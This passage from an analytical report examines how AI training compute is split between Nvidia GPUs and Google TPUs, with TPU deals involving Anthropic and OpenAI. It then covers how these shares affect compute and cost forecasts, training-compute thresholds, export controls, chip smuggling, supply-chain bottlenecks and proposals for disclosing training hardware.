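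Larger commitments followed in 2026, though the published figures differ. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes a securities filing in which Broadcom promised about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of the gigawatt for 2026. But in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan tells investors that an agreement reached in April covered "another five gigawatts". Either figure is well above the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic may have had in total at the end of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that delivery of the first gigawatt was under way by September 2026, backed by $35 billion of financing.

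OpenAI has moved more slowly. It began renting TPUs in mid-2025, but a spokesperson soon said it was only testing them and had no plans to use them at scale, according to CGTN's *OpenAI says no plans to use Google's AI chips at scale* (2025). That position seems to have changed. On 27 October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) confirmed the plan through its own source. The final terms are unknown, and both companies declined to comment.

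Neither company has said how much of this capacity it will use for training, and most of the chips have yet to be delivered. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) notes that Alphabet expects to record the vast majority of revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2027. Until now, outsiders could reasonably guess that an OpenAI model with no recorded chip had been trained on Nvidia GPUs, but that guess will be much less safe for models trained from 2027 on.

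## What do the shares mean for compute forecasts and for rules on chips?

Forecasters often assume that training compute will keep growing at its past rate. They can also separately forecast the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, which together determine training compute. Both methods rely on runs with known or estimated details, so gaps in the records carry over into the forecasts.

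### Growth in the largest runs

Epoch AI measured how fast each part has grown since 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at their release:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Length of run | 1.53× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× |

The last two rows should roughly agree, but the small gap between them would compound to a factor of two over five years. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because some records lack the number of chips and others the length of the run. When it used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main analysis because it had estimates for only 22 models.

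Training runs may soon stop getting longer, which would end one of these sources of growth. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and chips keep improving at the same pace, the number of chips would have to grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to make up the difference, and forecasts would depend even more on chip supply.

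The public record of cluster sizes is a poor guide to that supply. Epoch AI compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for its NASv3 model in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The number of chips grew by a factor of just over 20, or about 1.5 times a year. Google had already used more chips for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, but the comparison leaves out that run because Google did not report the number. Epoch AI's table lists an estimate of 57,000 TPUs for it. Ending the comparison with Gemini would give growth of about 1.8 times a year.

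The number of chips is a crude measure of a training run's size, since Gemini's 57,000 TPUs had no more rated computing power than Meta's 16,384 H100s.

The recent trend in cluster sizes is a trend in Nvidia clusters, because every model in Epoch AI's leading series after Gemini 1.0 Ultra comes from Meta or xAI, which both train mainly on Nvidia GPUs. The series ends with xAI's Grok 4, at 200,000 chips. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a compute estimate but no chip count, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither.

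### What a forecast based on Nvidia alone would miss

Suppose that a forecaster in 2024 predicted Nvidia's growth perfectly and assumed that TPU supply would grow at the same rate. The following table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2024 with the rough mid-2026 figures from the previous section, in millions of H100-equivalents per quarter:

| Maker | Third quarter of 2024 | Mid-2026 | Growth |
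|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.83 | 4.2 | 5.0× |
| Google (TPUs) | 0.18 | 2.0 | 10.9× |
| Both | 1.02 | 6.2 | 6.1× |

The forecast for both makers would have been 1.02 × 5.0, or 5.1 million, which is 17% too low. If both kept growing at these rates for another two years, the same method would give a forecast 40% too low. These percentages are as rough as the mid-2026 figures, but the error grows whenever the smaller supplier grows faster than the larger one.

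A forecast should therefore include all the major makers. Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted this rate to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not to the total in use.

This estimate also leaves out some chipmakers before 2024, when Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin. In the first quarter of that year, these three add about 232,000 H100-equivalents to the 693,000 from Nvidia and Google, so the recorded total jumps by a third because the data cover more companies. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, but a jump that large in the middle of the period probably raises it somewhat.

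The 3.3-fold annual rate also includes 2023, an exceptional year. Epoch AI has since found that quarterly capacity additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the lower rate is the better starting point for a forecast made now. Over three years, additions would grow 36-fold at the higher rate and 16-fold at the lower one.

Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while if the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking all of it would multiply their compute by only three to five. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once their share is much larger.

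### The cost of training on TPUs

Cost forecasts need a price for each chip, but for years Google didn't sell TPUs, so they had no sale price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses historical purchase prices for GPUs and estimated production costs for TPUs.

Their method charges a training run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, which gives:

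cost of chips ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the rate at which the chip is losing value at the start of the run. The full estimate adds servers, networking and electricity.

The estimated cost of training PaLM depends heavily on the price assumed for each chip. Google trained the model on TPU v4 chips for about 8.4 million chip-hours. At Epoch AI's later estimate of $3,389 per chip, and ignoring any loss of value before the run, the chip cost of the run was about $1 million. At $12,000, Epoch AI's price for an Nvidia A100, it would have been $3.7 million. The lower figure is closer to what Google spent, while a company that had to buy chips from another firm would have paid something closer to the higher one.

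These estimates can also change the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, based on 41 models. Among the 22 models left after they excluded those trained on TPUs, the rate was about threefold. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At threefold growth, the same calculation gives $2.6 billion.

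The higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. Excluding TPUs removes uncertain prices, but it also removes nearly half of the models, most of them presumably Google's. A cost trend for Nvidia-trained models may not hold for a company that designs its own chips.

### Why regulators are interested in chips

Nvidia's large share seems to make regulation easier, since a government could reach most AI developers through one supplier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of this argument. Chips are physical objects, whereas data and trained models are easy to copy. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, and regulators can measure computing power. Only a few companies control key steps in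 making the chips.

The first point holds for any maker's hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an analysis of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated that the Huawei site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, even though the site has no Nvidia or Google chips to trace.

Epoch AI's revisions of its TPU estimates show that measurement is harder than the argument suggests, at least for outsiders. A company can count its own chips, so regulators would do better to ask companies for the number than to infer it from revenue.

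Some rules set training-compute thresholds that are the same for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Ascend chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A regulator can apply both thresholds to a model whose chips are not recorded, as long as its training compute is known.

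Knowing which chip a developer used still helps to check its compute figure. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is so uncertain that the true figure could be below the EU threshold or above California's. A regulator that also knew the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation could calculate the compute much more precisely.

### Export controls and smuggling

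Controls on sales and exports apply to chips that change hands or cross a border, not to a TPU that Google designs and uses in its own American data centres. The US rules on AI chips are based on performance, so they can cover TPUs as well as GPUs, but before 2026 they applied to few TPUs because Google kept nearly all of them. That is changing as Google sells TPUs to outsiders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Oracle has become the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

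The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 240,000 of these chips, the A800 and H800, up to the end of 2023, by which time the government had tightened the rules to cover them. Nvidia then sold nearly a million H20s in 2024. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so those H20s came to about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

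The government later loosened the rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a much faster chip, case by case, and The Next Web later reported the first shipments to China. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably intended them for China. Those chips would provide almost five times the computing power of all the H20s sold in 2024.

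Some restricted chips also reach China illegally. Ríos and colleagues mention reports of illegal purchases, including a 2026 Fortune article about encrypted texts between smugglers. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). These accounts are good evidence that smuggling happens, but they don't show how much.

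Smuggling also distorts the records. Nvidia's revenue includes sales of chips that are later smuggled, but estimates of who owns those chips will be wrong, and developers that train on them have a reason not to name them. Chinese developers can also switch to Huawei's chips, as some have, and controls on American products don't cover those.

### The suppliers that Nvidia and Google share

Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their chips. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's study of chip components. That is well above Nvidia's share of new AI computing power. TSMC also developed CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to fast memory in virtually all high-end accelerators. The memory comes from a handful of companies, including SK Hynix and Micron.

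Regulators could therefore reach more chips through manufacturing than through sales. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. If it recorded chips as they left the packaging plant, it would include the TPUs that Google never sells. But it would need Taiwan's cooperation and would miss Huawei chips made in China.

Nvidia and Google compete for the same packaging capacity, so a forecaster can't predict each company's growth separately and add the results. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put capacity for this packaging, called CoWoS, at about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later. About 100,000 are expected by the end of 2026, so growth would slow from 87% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. Faster chips can provide more computing power per wafer, but if packaging is the bottleneck, additional TPUs will partly replace Nvidia GPUs.

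Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule requiring these five companies to report their AI chips, both those they bought and those they designed, would cover most of the world's capacity.

### Can regulators check how a chip is used?

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. Researchers are developing ways to tell the difference, but some of this work covers only Nvidia hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers nine Nvidia GPU models, from the laptop RTX 4050 to the B200 data-centre chip, but no TPUs. Its experiments used no more than eight GPUs at a time.

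The method uses readings from Nvidia's own management software, so applying it to TPUs would require equivalent readings from Google's chips and new tests. Until someone does that work, a rule based on such a method would work much better for OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia GPUs, than for Google DeepMind.

### Should developers have to name their chips?

Ríos and colleagues want developers to list training and inference hardware in every model's standard documentation, partly because hardware can affect a model's answers. Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding, and these differences can accumulate until the answer changes. In their most extreme example, the accuracy of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 on a difficult science test ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on which company was running the model.

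That example supports disclosing the hardware that runs a model, not the hardware that trained it. Every company was running the same trained model, so the training chips can't explain the difference.

The better argument for disclosing training hardware is that governments restricting chip exports need to know whether Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia, and forecasters need to know how much training has moved to TPUs. Voluntary disclosure can't settle either question because the gaps it leaves aren't random. A legal requirement to disclose would remove most of that bias, although developers using smuggled chips would still have a reason to lie.

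Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of regulating compute. A competitor that knows how many chips a run used and for how long can estimate the developer's training compute and budget. Details of a developer's suppliers could weaken the developer's position when it negotiates prices. Information about the size and location of a cluster could also help spies or saboteurs.

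These objections are much stronger for the number and location of chips than for their type. Google has already named the TPU generation used to train Gemini 1.5 Pro without giving the number of chips, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's main chip suppliers are public knowledge. A rule could require only that developers publish the types of chip used for each model and the approximate share of training compute that ran on each type. That would be enough to measure the Nvidia and TPU shares among the models the rule covered.

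Developers could instead report the sensitive details confidentially. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources and training time they used, and regulators can ask for that information. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets and let regulators check compute figures, but they would not add to the public record.
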